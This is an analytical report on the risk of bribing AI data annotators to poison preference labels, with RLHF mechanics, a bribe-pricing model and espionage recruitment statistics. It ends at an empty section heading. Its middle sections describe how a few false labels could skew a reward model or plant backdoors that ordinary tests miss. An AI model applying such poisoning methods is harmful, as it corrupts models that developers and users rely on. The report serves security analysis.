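# The risk that low-paid, remote AI data annotators are bribed to give malicious labels

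## Who labels AI training data and what a dishonest label can do

Data annotators are paid to label, rank, write or check the material that AI companies use to train and test their models. Many work remotely as contractors for a company other than the one that builds the model. Because their judgements shape the model's behaviour, an outsider who wanted to change that behaviour could try bribing some of them to judge dishonestly. *Poison the Well* (Falk and Brown, 2023), a policy paper from Australia's Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre, raised this possibility and said that nobody had yet considered the low-paid labelling workforce as a security problem. How serious the risk is depends on what such a bribe would cost, which depends on who the annotators are and what happens to a label after they submit it.

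### What annotators do

Labelling used to be mostly tagging. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) recounts how labellers taught self-driving cars to recognise pedestrians. Chatbots added other kinds of work. In the basic form, a model produces two or more answers to the same question and an annotator chooses the best one. This choice is called a preference label. Other annotators write ideal answers for a model to imitate, or do red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful or forbidden output so that its developer can correct the fault through training.

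More recently, AI companies have spent heavily on tests. A computer can check on its own whether a piece of code runs, but it can't check a financial analysis or an advertisement in the same way, so the companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to spell out what counts as good work in their fields. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026), a feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes how this work is split into many steps. Some people write the scoring criteria, called a rubric. Others grade the rubrics, use them to score chatbot answers, or write the ideal answer and the reasoning behind it. On some projects the annotator must also find a "stumper", a request that the model fails. Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data, has had teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants act out the daily business of an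 invented firm and produce a hundred or more documents about it, which another team then uses to make a model fail.

Annotators also check one another's work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology site 404 Media, includes extracts from instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work on projects for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Part of the reviewers' job is to catch contractors who let an AI do the labelling.

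### From the worker's screen to the model

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and produce preference labels. A worker picks a task from a dashboard and sees a user's prompt, without the username but sometimes with a summary of what that person has used the chatbot for. The worker writes down what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers.

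Suppose an annotator compares two answers, one accurate and the other flattering but wrong. An honest annotator marks the accurate answer higher, but a bribed one submits a false label that favors the flattering answer. A reviewer who happens to look at the item can reject the label, and the vendor, the company that recruits annotators and sells their work, may compare it with other annotators' labels for the same item. If nobody objects, the label goes to the developer with the rest of the batch.

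The developer uses the labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. In the usual arrangement the labels first train a reward model, a separate model that reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The scores translate into a predicted chance that a person would choose A over B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

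Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' recorded choices. If the reward model already scores A two points above B, it predicts that a person will pick A 88% of the time. One more honest vote for A hardly changes the scores, because it agrees with the prediction. A dishonest vote for B contradicts the prediction, so it changes the scores about seven times as much (0.88 against 0.12).

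Honest labels on similar questions counteract false ones, though. If every honest annotator prefers A and one label in ten is false, A's lead settles at about 2.2 points. With one false label in four it settles at 1.1, and it disappears only when half the labels are false. A few false labels therefore have little effect on the score for a subject that many people have rated, but they could decide it for a rare subject or an odd kind of request that few other annotators see.

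Once the reward model is ready, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more frequent. A false label therefore affects the chatbot indirectly, by making the scoring rule slightly wrong, and training applies that rule to any number of conversations that no annotator has read. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so a false label affects it directly.

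A false rubric could plausibly do more damage than a false preference label, because a developer can apply the same scoring criteria to every attempt a model makes at a task, while a preference label covers only one comparison. But a false rubric may also be easier to detect, because other annotators read it closely and grade it, than a false preference, which may be a single click.

### Platforms, offices and experts

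Annotators fall roughly into three groups, though some vendors draw on more than one. The first group signs up on open online platforms and does small tasks from home as they appear. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is the oldest well-known example of such a platform, and Remotasks, owned by the vendor Scale AI, drew many workers in the Philippines. Falk and Brown cite an estimate that about two million Filipinos did this "crowdwork" in 2023.

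Outsourcing offices hire staff and sell their labour to technology companies under contract. The standard example is Kenya, where OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to a firm in November 2021, some describing extreme violence and abuse. The firm's workers labelled them for a content filter. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, found Kenyans still doing underpaid training and moderation work in March 2026. By then, a Data Labelers Association was advocating for them. Current headcounts for these offices are hard to find.

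The best recent figures are for expert contractors. Mercor pays 30,000 of them more than $4 million a day, or roughly $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Scale AI claims a pool of more than 700,000 people with degrees. The two headcounts are not comparable, because Mercor counts people who work in a given week and Scale AI appears to count everyone it could call on. According to one of the internal documents that Cox obtained, the workforce on some OpenAI projects is above 10,000. The vendors also recruit well beyond law and finance, and 科技迷M found them advertising for chefs, archivists, private detectives and police sergeants.

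At least one other company, and often more than one, stands between the developer and the worker. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as middlemen that supply experts to developers such as OpenAI and Meta. In 科技迷M's account, a worker who goes by Katya clicked on a LinkedIn advertisement from a firm called Crossing Hurdles and landed on a Mercor page that asked her to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI. She closed the tab because it looked suspicious, but did the interview some weeks later after a message invited her to apply to Mercor. Before starting work she had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". Projects have code names, and workers who discover the client's identity are not allowed to tell even their colleagues.

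This secrecy makes an annotator less useful to a briber who wants to target a specific model, because an annotator who does not know whose model she is training cannot promise that her labels will reach it. But the same layers may also help a briber, because they separate the developer from the annotators and leave it dependent on the vendor to notice that something is wrong. The secrecy is also incomplete. The contractors on Project Lily knew that they were reading ChatGPT conversations, and Cox saw their instruction guides, their chat channels and some of the prompts.

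### Poisoning, backdoors and ordinary bad work

Data poisoning means putting harmful or false examples into training data to change how a model behaves. Falk and Brown take four types from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Availability poisoning degrades a model's overall performance until it is useless. Targeted poisoning changes its response to one or a few inputs. Backdoor poisoning adds a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Model poisoning tampers with the trained model itself.

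Annotators have no access to the trained model, so they cannot carry out model poisoning. Availability poisoning is also a poor fit because it would take many false labels, and a developer would notice that the model had got worse. A small group of bribed workers would more plausibly aim for a narrow fault or a backdoor. Backdoors are harder to find than narrow faults because ordinary tests do not contain the cue that triggers them. According to Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, an effective attack leaves the model's accuracy on clean test data within about 1% of what it was before.

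Most bad labels have nothing to do with sabotage, and some are just careless. Hershkovitz cites research on Mechanical Turk by Douglas Ahler and colleagues, who found that 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. Partly from this, he infers that coordinated annotators making up only 3% to 5% of a workforce could significantly alter a model. The Mechanical Turk figure is weak evidence for this, because careless answers err in different directions and partly cancel out, whereas coordinated ones all push the same way. But so many unreliable answers do make a dishonest annotator harder to detect.

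Other bad labels come from workers who want the pay without the effort and do not care what the model learns. In 2026, they usually have an AI do the task. A retail specialist told 科技迷M that she turned off her monitoring software and asked chatbots for help after Mercor cut the time allowed per task from eight hours to three and a half. One contractor told Cox that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught using AI this way, and Mercor says it removes anyone it confirms has done so. Vendors clearly detect some dishonesty, but reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. A person who reads two answers at a normal pace and deliberately picks the worse one shows none of these signs.

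Malicious labelling is meant to affect the model. Cox spoke to one anonymous contractor, with experience at several AI companies, who admitted to it. This person sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage training, and at other times chose at random without paying attention. The motive was hostility to the work, and Cox mentions no payment for the sabotage. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating prompts too. This is one person's unverified account, but it suggests that a worker can label maliciously for some time and keep the job.

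A bribed annotator would combine the last two motives, working for money and labelling to cause harm. The resulting labels could look exactly like careless mistakes.

### The bribery hypothesis and the public record

Falk and Brown wrote that poor workers and corrupt officials in developing countries may be especially vulnerable to outsiders who offer money for manipulated labels. They named Kenya, Uganda, the Philippines and Venezuela as places where labelling work had gone, and pointed to endemic public corruption there and to Chinese and Russian interests in Africa and South America. They worried more about pressure applied through corrupt officials than about direct payment to workers.

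The argument is circumstantial, as they more or less concede by calling it a hypothesis. Corruption in a country's public service is weak evidence about the staff of a private labelling firm, and an official who wanted to alter labels would still have to pressure someone who handles them. Their figure for how much of the training data an attacker must corrupt, 0.01%, comes from research on content scraped from the web, where an attacker doesn't need an annotator. That research also describes a method cheaper than bribery. For $60, the researchers could buy lapsed web domains and fill them with images that would end up in large training sets. Bribing an annotator makes most sense for data that an outsider cannot reach through the open web, most obviously preference labels.

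The hypothesis is also out of date in one respect. Falk and Brown had in mind workers in poor countries earning about $2 an hour. The 2026 workforce includes American screenwriters and marketing writers who took up annotation after losing other work, some of whom have no other income. Their higher hourly pay may or may not make them harder to bribe, but financial need is clearly not limited to the countries on the 2023 list.

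Falk and Brown considered whether anyone had bribed annotators to mislabel data and reported "no evidence that such attacks have yet occurred". A search of news coverage found no report of an annotator taking an outsider's money to falsify labels, but it did not cover court records or the research literature. Hershkovitz wrote in April 2026 that adversaries increasingly exploit crowdsourced labelling platforms, but he cited technical papers and named no incident. None of his four main examples of poisoning involves a bribed annotator. They are the users who corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, the manipulation of Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, a Russian-linked network of propaganda sites, and a research study on dosing the drug warfarin.

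The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that bribery is rare than it would be for a crime like bank robbery. Annotators work under confidentiality agreements, and vendors and developers have little reason to disclose that annotators took bribes. Even a vendor that spotted the false labels might dismiss the worker for poor quality and never learn that someone had paid for them.

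## What sets the lowest bribe an annotator would accept

An annotator who accepts a bribe to label falsely gains the money but risks losing the job. Economists have modelled this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly for police officers and tax inspectors, and their models apply to annotators with a few changes.

### The threat of losing the job

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) is about how to keep officials from taking money to look the other way. Its solution, quoted in Aidt's 2003 survey *Economic Analysis of Corruption*, was to "raise the salaries of enforcers above what they could get elsewhere". An official who earns more than the going rate loses that extra pay if the employer dismisses them.

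Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, gives a one-line version. An official earns w and could earn v in another job. If the official takes a bribe b, there is a probability p that the employer finds out, in which case the official ends up with v. Otherwise the official has b + w. Honesty and corruption are equally attractive when

w = pv + (1 − p)(b + w), or w − v = b(1 − p)/p

The extra pay needed to keep an official honest rises steeply as detection gets worse. Deterring a $100 bribe takes $100 of extra pay if the employer catches half of all bribe-takers, and $1,900 if the employer catches one in twenty.

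Few employers could afford that, so Becker and Stigler also proposed a way to recover the money. In Aidt's summary, new officials post a bond as large as the temptation they will face. They receive the interest on it as a salary supplement and get the capital back as a pension, unless the employer catches them taking a bribe. Some blockchains similarly require validators to deposit money for the right to confirm transactions, and validators who cheat forfeit some of it. *Economic Security of Multiple Shared Security Protocols* (2025) models a validator who accepts a bribe only if it exceeds the honest rewards plus the forfeited deposit.

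Annotators probably won't post bonds. Someone on $2 an hour has little to deposit, and an employer who holds a bond has a reason to accuse the worker falsely and keep it. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, doubted that these two problems fully explained why bonds are rare, since most workers could put up at least some cash. They thought legal limits on penalties in contracts and the damage to morale mattered more. An employer who cannot take a large bond has to pay more than the going rate, monitor the staff, or both.

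Becker and Stigler's argument depends on dismissal being costly, and Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out when it is. Their workers choose between making an effort and shirking. A worker makes the effort if

q × (value of having the job − value of being unemployed) ≥ e

where q is the chance that the employer catches a shirker and e is the effort that shirking saves. If a dismissed worker could walk straight into an equally good job, the bracket would be zero and everyone would shirk. A worker who expects the job to end soon for other reasons also has less to lose. Such a worker, they wrote, "might as well cheat on the firm".

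An annotator offered a bribe faces the same choice as a worker deciding whether to shirk, except that the gain is the bribe instead of saved effort. How much dismissal hurts depends on whether other vendors would hire the annotator. In the basic model, dismissal carries no stigma because all workers are identical, so a new employer learns nothing from it. Shapiro and Stiglitz accepted that concern for their reputation can keep real workers diligent, but expected this to work less well in low-skilled jobs, where employers give less weight to work history. If annotation vendors do not tell one another whom they have dismissed, an annotator dismissed by one can apply to another with a clean record.

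### When the employer would rather tolerate bribery

An employer also has to decide whether honesty is worth paying for. Besley and McLaren (1993), in *Taxes and Bribery*, compared three wages a government could offer its tax inspectors. A reservation wage matches what inspectors could earn elsewhere. An efficiency wage is high enough to deter bribery. A capitulation wage is so low that only dishonest people, who count on bribes to make up the difference, take the job. Besley and McLaren judged each wage by the tax revenue left after administrative costs and found conditions under which each does best. Aidt explains that a capitulation wage can do best if few firms owe tax and most potential inspectors are corruptible. The government then saves on wages and collects tax only when it uncovers a bribe.

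A capitulation wage would make no sense for annotators, because bribes are surely too rare to live on. But a vendor could reasonably choose the reservation wage over the efficiency wage. Paying 10,000 annotators $20 a week more than they could earn elsewhere would cost about $10 million a year. Unless the vendor expects bribery to cost it more than that, or the extra pay brings other benefits, such as better work, it does better to pay the going rate and accept the risk.

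A vendor may lose little when its annotators give malicious labels. Shapiro and Stiglitz predict that firms pay more when a badly behaved worker can do them more damage, but they assume that the firm paying the wages also suffers the damage. In annotation, the vendor pays the annotator, while most of the harm from a poisoned model falls on the developer and its users.

### A formula for the lowest acceptable bribe

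For an annotator, these ideas combine into a formula for the lowest acceptable bribe, b*, which is the smallest payment that leaves the worker no worse off for cheating. It covers one bribe for one week of false labels, and it assumes that the worker cares as much about money next month as about money today. The terms are:

- M, the worker's moral cost: the sum that would just make up for their reluctance to cheat
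- q, the detection probability: the chance that the vendor catches a bribed worker
- F, the cost to the worker of any penalty beyond dismissal, such as a fine, and s, the chance that a caught worker suffers it
- w, the worker's weekly pay, and v, the weekly pay in the best alternative
- σ, the chance that the job lasts another week if the worker is honest

Each week in the job is worth w − v more than the alternative. This difference is the job premium. An honest worker still has the job next week with probability σ, the week after with probability σ², and so on. The sum σ + σ² + σ³ + … equals σ/(1 − σ), which is the number of further weeks the worker can expect. Dismissal therefore costs σ(w − v)/(1 − σ) in lost premium. A caught worker also faces an average penalty of sF. The worker bears both costs only if the vendor catches them, so they count at a weight of q. M counts in full, because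 a reluctant worker dislikes cheating whether or not anyone finds out:

b* = M + q[sF + σ(w − v)/(1 − σ)]

A higher-paid worker may accept a smaller bribe if their job pays little more than they could earn elsewhere. In an example where M and F are zero, q is 5% and σ is 0.9, each worker can expect nine more weeks of work. A worker who earns $100 a week and could earn $80 elsewhere would lose nine times $20, or $180, if dismissed. The lowest bribe this worker would accept, b*, is 5% of that, or $9. A worker who earns $1,500 a week and could earn $1,490 elsewhere would lose nine times $10, or $90, so b* is $4.50.

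This part of the formula depends on the job premium, not pay as such. A lawyer who can replace one annotation contract with another risks very little by cheating, while someone with no comparable work nearby may risk a lot even at a far lower wage. Job security also matters. If σ were 0.5, the $100 worker could expect only one more week in the job, and b* would fall to $1.

The same threshold holds for a bribe paid every week, provided q stays at 5% a week. An honest worker paid $100 a week expects to keep the job for ten weeks, counting the current one, and earns $20 a week more than the alternative pays, for a total gain of $200. A worker who also takes a $9 bribe each week earns $29 a week more than the alternative pays but lasts only about seven weeks on average, so the total gain is still about $200.

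In Aidt's model, unlike this one, officials who get caught forfeit the bribe. That would raise b* in the example by only about 5%.

The value of q should include only the risk that taking a bribe adds. An annotator who already lets a chatbot do the labelling may lose the job for that alone. Dickens and colleagues repeat Stigler's point that if a minor offence already carries the maximum penalty, nothing discourages the offender from moving on to a major one. A vendor that dismisses people for using AI cannot itself punish bribe-taking more harshly.

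Detection can also get worse as dishonesty spreads. Olken illustrates this with a model in which the chance of detection is one minus the share of people who are corrupt. If 10% are corrupt, a bribe has to be nine times the job premium to tempt anyone, but if half are, a bribe equal to the premium is enough. These numbers are only illustrative. In annotation, reviewers who are busy weeding out AI-written work plausibly have less attention for subtler problems. The reviewers are also contractors, so an outsider could try to bribe them too.

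### Poverty and moral cost

The formula so far treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. A $50 bribe is half a week's pay for the worker who earns $100 a week, but a thirtieth for the one who earns $1,500. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, an extra $50 that week adds about twelve times as much to the lower-paid worker's satisfaction as to the higher-paid worker's.

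Poverty lowers the smallest bribe a worker would accept mainly by lowering M, the sum that would make up for the worker's guilt. Each dollar matters more to a poorer worker, so a smaller sum makes up for the same guilt. A poorer worker also values an extra $50 more, but dreads losing a $20 premium more, and these two effects roughly cancel.

Suppose the two workers feel equally bad about sabotaging a model, and each would need a fifth of a week's pay to make up for that feeling. M is then $20 for the poorer worker and $300 for the other, which raises their lowest acceptable bribes to $29 and $304.50. The poorer worker's lowest bribe was twice the other's when M was zero, but it is now about a tenth of the other's.

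Urgent need can also lower the bribe a worker would accept. Someone whose rent is due tomorrow may care little about premiums spread over the next nine weeks, so the formula overstates what they would ask for. But need can also make people cautious. For a worker with no savings and no other source of income, v may be close to zero, which makes the job premium large.

M could easily be the largest term. In the example it makes up about two-thirds of the poorer worker's price and nearly all of the richer worker's. If only the monetary part mattered, almost anyone in a short-term job with weak checks would sabotage it for a few dollars, and presumably most people wouldn't. M is also the hardest term to measure, because people have an incentive to overstate their honesty when asked.

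However, a briber only needs to find workers who would accept less than the average worker would. Aidt divides officials into those who are honest whatever the bribe and those who will take one if it pays. If 1% of a workforce of 10,000 would falsify labels for $9, that is still 100 people. Some workers may even want to falsify labels, as the contractor who told Cox about picking the worst answers out of hostility to the work apparently did, which would make their M negative.

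How wrong the act feels also depends on how much harm it appears to do. The harm is much less obvious when an annotator picks the worse of two chatbot answers than when a customs officer lets through a lorry full of contraband. An annotator who believes, as that contractor did, that hundreds of other people's ratings will outweigh a false one may feel hardly any guilt.

### What the briber has to pay

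The lowest bribe an annotator would accept, b*, is only a minimum, and the actual price depends on bargaining. In Aidt's model, the official has all the bargaining power and takes everything the briber stands to gain. In annotation, the briber probably has more power because they can choose among thousands of interchangeable workers, so the price should stay fairly close to b*. A specialist whose ratings largely decide how a model handles a rare subject could ask for far more.

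A briber who cannot see each person's M may also have to offer everyone the same amount, set high enough to satisfy the most reluctant person the scheme needs. The blockchain model in *Economic Security of Multiple Shared Security Protocols* likewise prices a whole group of bribed validators at the rate its most demanding member requires. It also lets the attacker choose the cheapest of several targets. Similarly, a briber who could achieve the same result through any of several vendors would choose the one with the lowest job premiums and the weakest checks.

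The total cost of a scheme is then

number recruited × bribe + search costs + (chance of exposure × cost of exposure)

*Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of how attackers could manipulate crowdsourced fact-checking, adds up costs in a similar way. Its attacker pays to train a model, acquire accounts and cast votes, and the total rises with the number of votes the attack requires. Maintaining the accounts costs far more than the rest. The study leaves out damage to reputation because the accounts are disposable, but a briber has to count it because anyone who hears the offer can report it.

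Aidt points out that partners in corruption also spend resources finding each other and keeping the deal secret. In the model, only a fraction of each bribe reaches the official, because secrecy uses up the rest. If half were lost, the briber would have to spend $18 to give an annotator $9.

Exposure is likely to be a bigger problem for the briber than the bribes themselves. Suppose each person approached has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If the briber approaches fifty people, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that somebody does. If one person in five accepts a $9 bribe, the briber gets ten recruits for $90. If exposure would cost the briber $100,000, the risk adds an expected cost of about $64,000.

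The 2% is an assumption, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. Annotators on the same project often share chat channels, so one suspicious person can warn many others, and the approaches are then not independent. But a report only matters if someone acts on it. A worker who does not know which developer the labels are for can report only to the vendor, which may ignore the report. Exposure could ruin a rival company with offices and customers in the same country as the developer, while an anonymous briber abroad might lose only the scheme.

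### Paying for labels that never come

The formula leaves out the possibility that a worker takes the bribe and then labels honestly. Many who accept may do this, because it carries no risk from label checks and less guilt than giving malicious labels.

*Bribery* (Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which two participants competed for a prize, a referee picked the winner, and both competitors could send the referee a bribe. The bribes distorted referees' decisions when referees could keep only the winner's bribe, but had no influence when referees kept both bribes regardless of who won. The referee's task is close to preference labelling, so if annotators behave like the referees, a payment that does not depend on the label buys little or nothing.

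The briber would therefore want to pay by results, but can't easily see them. In the experiment, the referee's choice decided who won, whereas the vendor and the developer keep an annotator's labels confidential. Even if the finished model behaved as the briber hoped, the briber would not know which recruits had given the requested labels, or whether the bribes had made any difference. A worker could offer some proof, but an investigator might find it. Collecting proof would therefore raise q, and with it the bribe that the worker demands.

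The annotator also risks not being paid, and as Aidt notes, no court will enforce a corrupt contract. A worker who expects a 50% chance of not being paid would need a promise of $18 to match a certain $9. Repeated dealings would give both sides a reason to keep their word, but they would also leave more traces and more opportunities for someone to reveal the scheme.

Unreliable recruits also increase the risk of exposure. If half of those who accept a bribe then label honestly, a briber who needs ten saboteurs must recruit twenty people. If one person in five accepts, the briber must approach a hundred. If each approach has a 2% chance of being reported, the chance that none of them is reported is about 13%.

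### Threats, deception and conviction

There are other ways to get false labels from an annotator besides bribery, and they may cost less than b*. The formula assumes that a worker who refuses loses nothing. A threatened worker would lose something by refusing, and that loss is subtracted from the lowest acceptable bribe, which may fall below zero. Falk and Brown's main concern, pressure through corrupt officials, is an example. The person making the threat may not need to pay the annotator at all, although the official may well want money.

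Deceiving annotators removes the need to compensate them for guilt or fear of punishment, because they believe the client wants the answers they are giving. Vendors hide their clients' identity, so workers are used to following instructions whose origin they cannot check. Someone who falsifies labels out of political conviction or anger at an employer may also need no payment, and may accept a risk of dismissal that would deter someone motivated by money.

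Finally, workers decide based on their own guess at q. A vendor's effective checks may catch a bribed annotator, but if workers don't know about them, they don't raise the lowest bribe a worker would accept. Conspicuous monitoring software could raise that minimum even if the software catches almost no one.

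## How spies have been recruited and what they were paid

No known case shows how large a bribe an annotator would take, so any estimate has to draw on other crimes in which outsiders paid people to betray an employer or a country. Espionage has a long public record. It also bears on the moral cost M and on how likely the person taking the money thinks they are to be caught, both of which are hard to observe in annotators.

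### The recruitment cycle and two lists of motives

Intelligence services call a person who spies for them an agent, and the employee who recruits and directs the agent a case officer. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), published in the CIA's journal, describes recruitment as a cycle of six steps. The officer first spots someone who might have useful information, then assesses whether that person has access to it and what might persuade them to share it. Next, the officer develops the relationship and sees how the person responds to minor requests. Only after that, the officer asks the person to become an agent. If the person agrees, the officer trains and handles them, setting tasks and collecting results. The cycle ends when another officer takes over or the relationship stops.

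The usual explanation of why people agree to spy is MICE, short for money, ideology, compromise and ego. Compromise covers blackmail and other coercion, and ego includes wounded pride and the wish for revenge. Burkett thought MICE too crude and cited Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer whose debts explain his first sale to the Soviets much better than what he gave them next. Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 to make a single sale for $50,000 to avoid bankruptcy. The KGB officer who dealt with him paid the money and then talked about keeping him safe. Ames responded by writing down the names of virtually all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union, and went on to earn an estimated $2.7 million.

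Burkett's alternative is RASCLS, which takes six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. People tend to return favours, defer to those who seem to be in charge, and want what may soon be unavailable. They also tend to agree to more after agreeing to something small, say yes more readily to people they like, and look to others to see what is normal. MICE lists reasons for spying, while RASCLS lists ways to influence someone, so they compete less than Burkett suggests. Cialdini's experiments dealt with everyday requests, and a handful of famous spy cases is weak evidence that the same principles explain treason.

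Burkett describes the limits of money and threats. The CIA's wartime predecessor told its recruiters, in capital letters, not to try to buy people. Burkett warns that a committed agent may become unreliable if treated as hired help, and that coerced agents are resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment. An annotator under threat could do even less, because whoever made the threat cannot see the labels.

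### What Americans who spied were paid

The best figures come from PERSEREC, a research centre of the US Defense Department that has collected espionage cases since the 1980s. Its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people, of whom 68 began spying before 1980, 74 in the 1980s and 67 from 1990 onwards. Most were convicted, but the study also includes people who defected, died before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. Coders used a detailed codebook and worked mainly from press reports, biographies and other published accounts. When a person had several motives, the coders ranked them, which Herbig concedes was subjective.

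More than half of the spies volunteered. The share was 51% before 1980, 64% in the 1980s and 59% since 1990. Of the 27 recruits since 1990, 16 dealt with a foreign intelligence service from the start, and friends or relatives brought in the other 11.

Money was among the motives of 37 of the 67 recent spies (55%), and the main or only motive of 25 (37%). Herbig's summary gives money as a motive for 28% of them, but that figure is money's share of all the motives coded, and most of the spies had more than one. In the table, "divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States, and "ingratiation" means wanting to please someone, such as a friend or lover.

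| Motive of the 67 who began since 1990 | Main or only motive | Among the motives |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 25 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 24 | 30 |
| Grievance, usually about work | 10 | 20 |
| Ingratiation | 7 | 22 |
| Recognition | 1 | 18 |
| Thrills | 0 | 5 |
| Coercion | 0 | 2 |

Only seven of the 67 spied purely for money, compared with 26 of the 74 who began in the 1980s.

An earlier edition of the study, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2008), found that the share of spies who received no payment rose from 34% before 1980 to 59% in the 1980s and 81% (22 of 27) since 1990. The 2017 edition extends the last period to 2015 and has payment information on 50 people from it, of whom 34 (68%) received nothing. The figures for the earlier periods barely changed. The newer data therefore still show a rise, but a smaller one, and only about half of the cases added since 2008 were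 unpaid.

Across all three periods, 94 people received no money, but this does not mean they were all willing to spy for nothing. The authorities intercepted 46 of them before they could hand anything over. Another 24 acted from conviction and did not ask for payment. Excluding the 46 who were intercepted, the unpaid share for the whole study falls to 48 out of 126, or 38%.

Sixteen of the people who began spying since 1990 are known to have received money. Four got between $1,000 and $9,999, nine got between $10,000 and $99,999, and three got between $100,000 and $999,999. These are totals, often for several years of work, so they don't show how much a spy was paid for a single act.

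### What a sample of caught spies leaves out

Both editions count only spies whom the authorities found and publicly identified. Robert Lipka, a clerk at the National Security Agency, sold documents to the Soviet Union in the 1960s for $27,000 and stopped after complaining that the pay was too low for the risk. The FBI did not arrest him until 1996, and if he had died a few years earlier, the data would probably not include him.

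The spies missing from the data may well differ from the known ones. The FBI watches the embassies where many volunteers go, and its agents pose as foreign buyers to catch people offering secrets. These methods are best at catching amateurs, who have no earnings to report, so the data probably overstate how many spies work for nothing. Some payments stay hidden even after an arrest. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who spied for Russia in the 1990s, admitted to receiving $300,000, far more than the FBI had realised. But high earnings can give a spy away. Of the 209 people in the 2017 edition, 44 showed unexplained wealth while spying. Ames, whose salary was below $70,000, paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house.

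Changes in prosecution also affect the trend. Conventional espionage, in which someone passes protected defence information to a foreign government, made up about 95% of the cases before 1990 and 78% after. The other cases after 1990 include leaks to the press, whose sources seldom expect to make money.

The largest gap is that neither edition records how many Americans turned down an approach, so the two editions cannot show what share of people would accept a given sum. A briber of annotators would most need to know that share, because every refusal adds to the risk of exposure.

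### Small payments from Iran

Iran has hired Israelis who, unlike most of the Americans in these studies, had no job that gave them something to sell. *Spy Versus Spy*, a 2025 article by two researchers at the Washington Institute, a think tank, counts 31 Iranian plots since 2013 that involved Israeli citizens, with more than 45 participants. Handlers found most of them through Telegram, WhatsApp and social media. Some recruits sprayed graffiti or put up posters. Others photographed military bases, started fires or joined murder plots, none of which succeeded. Money was involved in 20 of the 31 cases, usually as cryptocurrency.

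Iran has almost dropped the slow development stage of the classic recruitment cycle. Some of the murder plots were under way nine days after recruitment. The Washington Institute calls the method "shotgun recruitment", and Iran has kept using it despite constant exposure. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, stopped 120 Iranian espionage incidents in 2025, and 25 people were indicted that year. *VIPs This Way Please* (2026), from FDD, another Washington think tank, describes a new stage of one such recruitment campaign on social media. A state whose handlers are abroad and anonymous can evidently lose many recruits and keep recruiting.

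The payments vary widely, and many of the reported sums are still allegations. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) summarises a Haaretz investigation into at least 70 arrests. Nearly all the suspects received a few hundred dollars at most. IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* mentions a 14-year-old who allegedly took about $1,170. Fox News reports that a network of seven suspects received about $300,000, or about $43,000 each if they shared it equally. According to the same report, a reservist in Israel's Iron Dome air defence system allegedly received $1,000, even though he had far more to offer than an ordinary civilian.

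Courts have convicted several recruits. Alexander Granovsky set fire to nine vehicles and photographed energy sites and the neighbourhood of the politician Benny Gantz. *Precedent-setting sentence for man who worked for Iran* (Harari, 2026) reports that he received thousands of dollars, and *Cash for chaos* (Cohen and Cohen, 2026) reports that he was sentenced to 13 years in prison. Fares Abu al-Hija hid phones and photographed sites for a Telegram handler called "Martin", and police arrested him at the home of Yoav Gallant, a former defence minister. He was sentenced to 4.5 years, according to *Israeli jailed 4.5 years for spying for Iran* (Glikman, 2026). Dimitri Cohen got more than eight years for contact with a foreign agent and an attempt to pass on information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Haifa man sentenced for spying on behalf of Iran*.

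The payments look absurdly low next to these prison sentences. A person who would want $20,000 to make up for each year in prison would want $90,000 for four and a half years. Accepting $1,000 to risk that sentence makes sense for them only if they put the chance of prison below about 1.1%. Some recruits presumably thought the risk was that small, and others may not have thought about it. As part of its response, Israel tried to raise the perceived risk with an advertising campaign called "Easy Money, Heavy Price", which warned that people had gone to prison for payments of about $1,500.

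Recruits may also not have known what they were doing, but the sources conflict on this. According to the Washington Institute, those involved in 25 of the 31 plots knew or suspected that they were working for Iran, though many told themselves that it fell short of real spying. Haaretz, as summarised by New Lines Magazine, found that most of the people arrested were "clueless" and convinced that they had answered a genuine job offer. The two groups overlap only partly, and Haaretz looked at a later wave of arrests. Suspects also have a reason to plead ignorance, but some tasks were so dull that ignorance is believable, such as when one young man had to buy a packet of cigarettes and photograph it.

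### Arsonists in Europe and employees at Twitter

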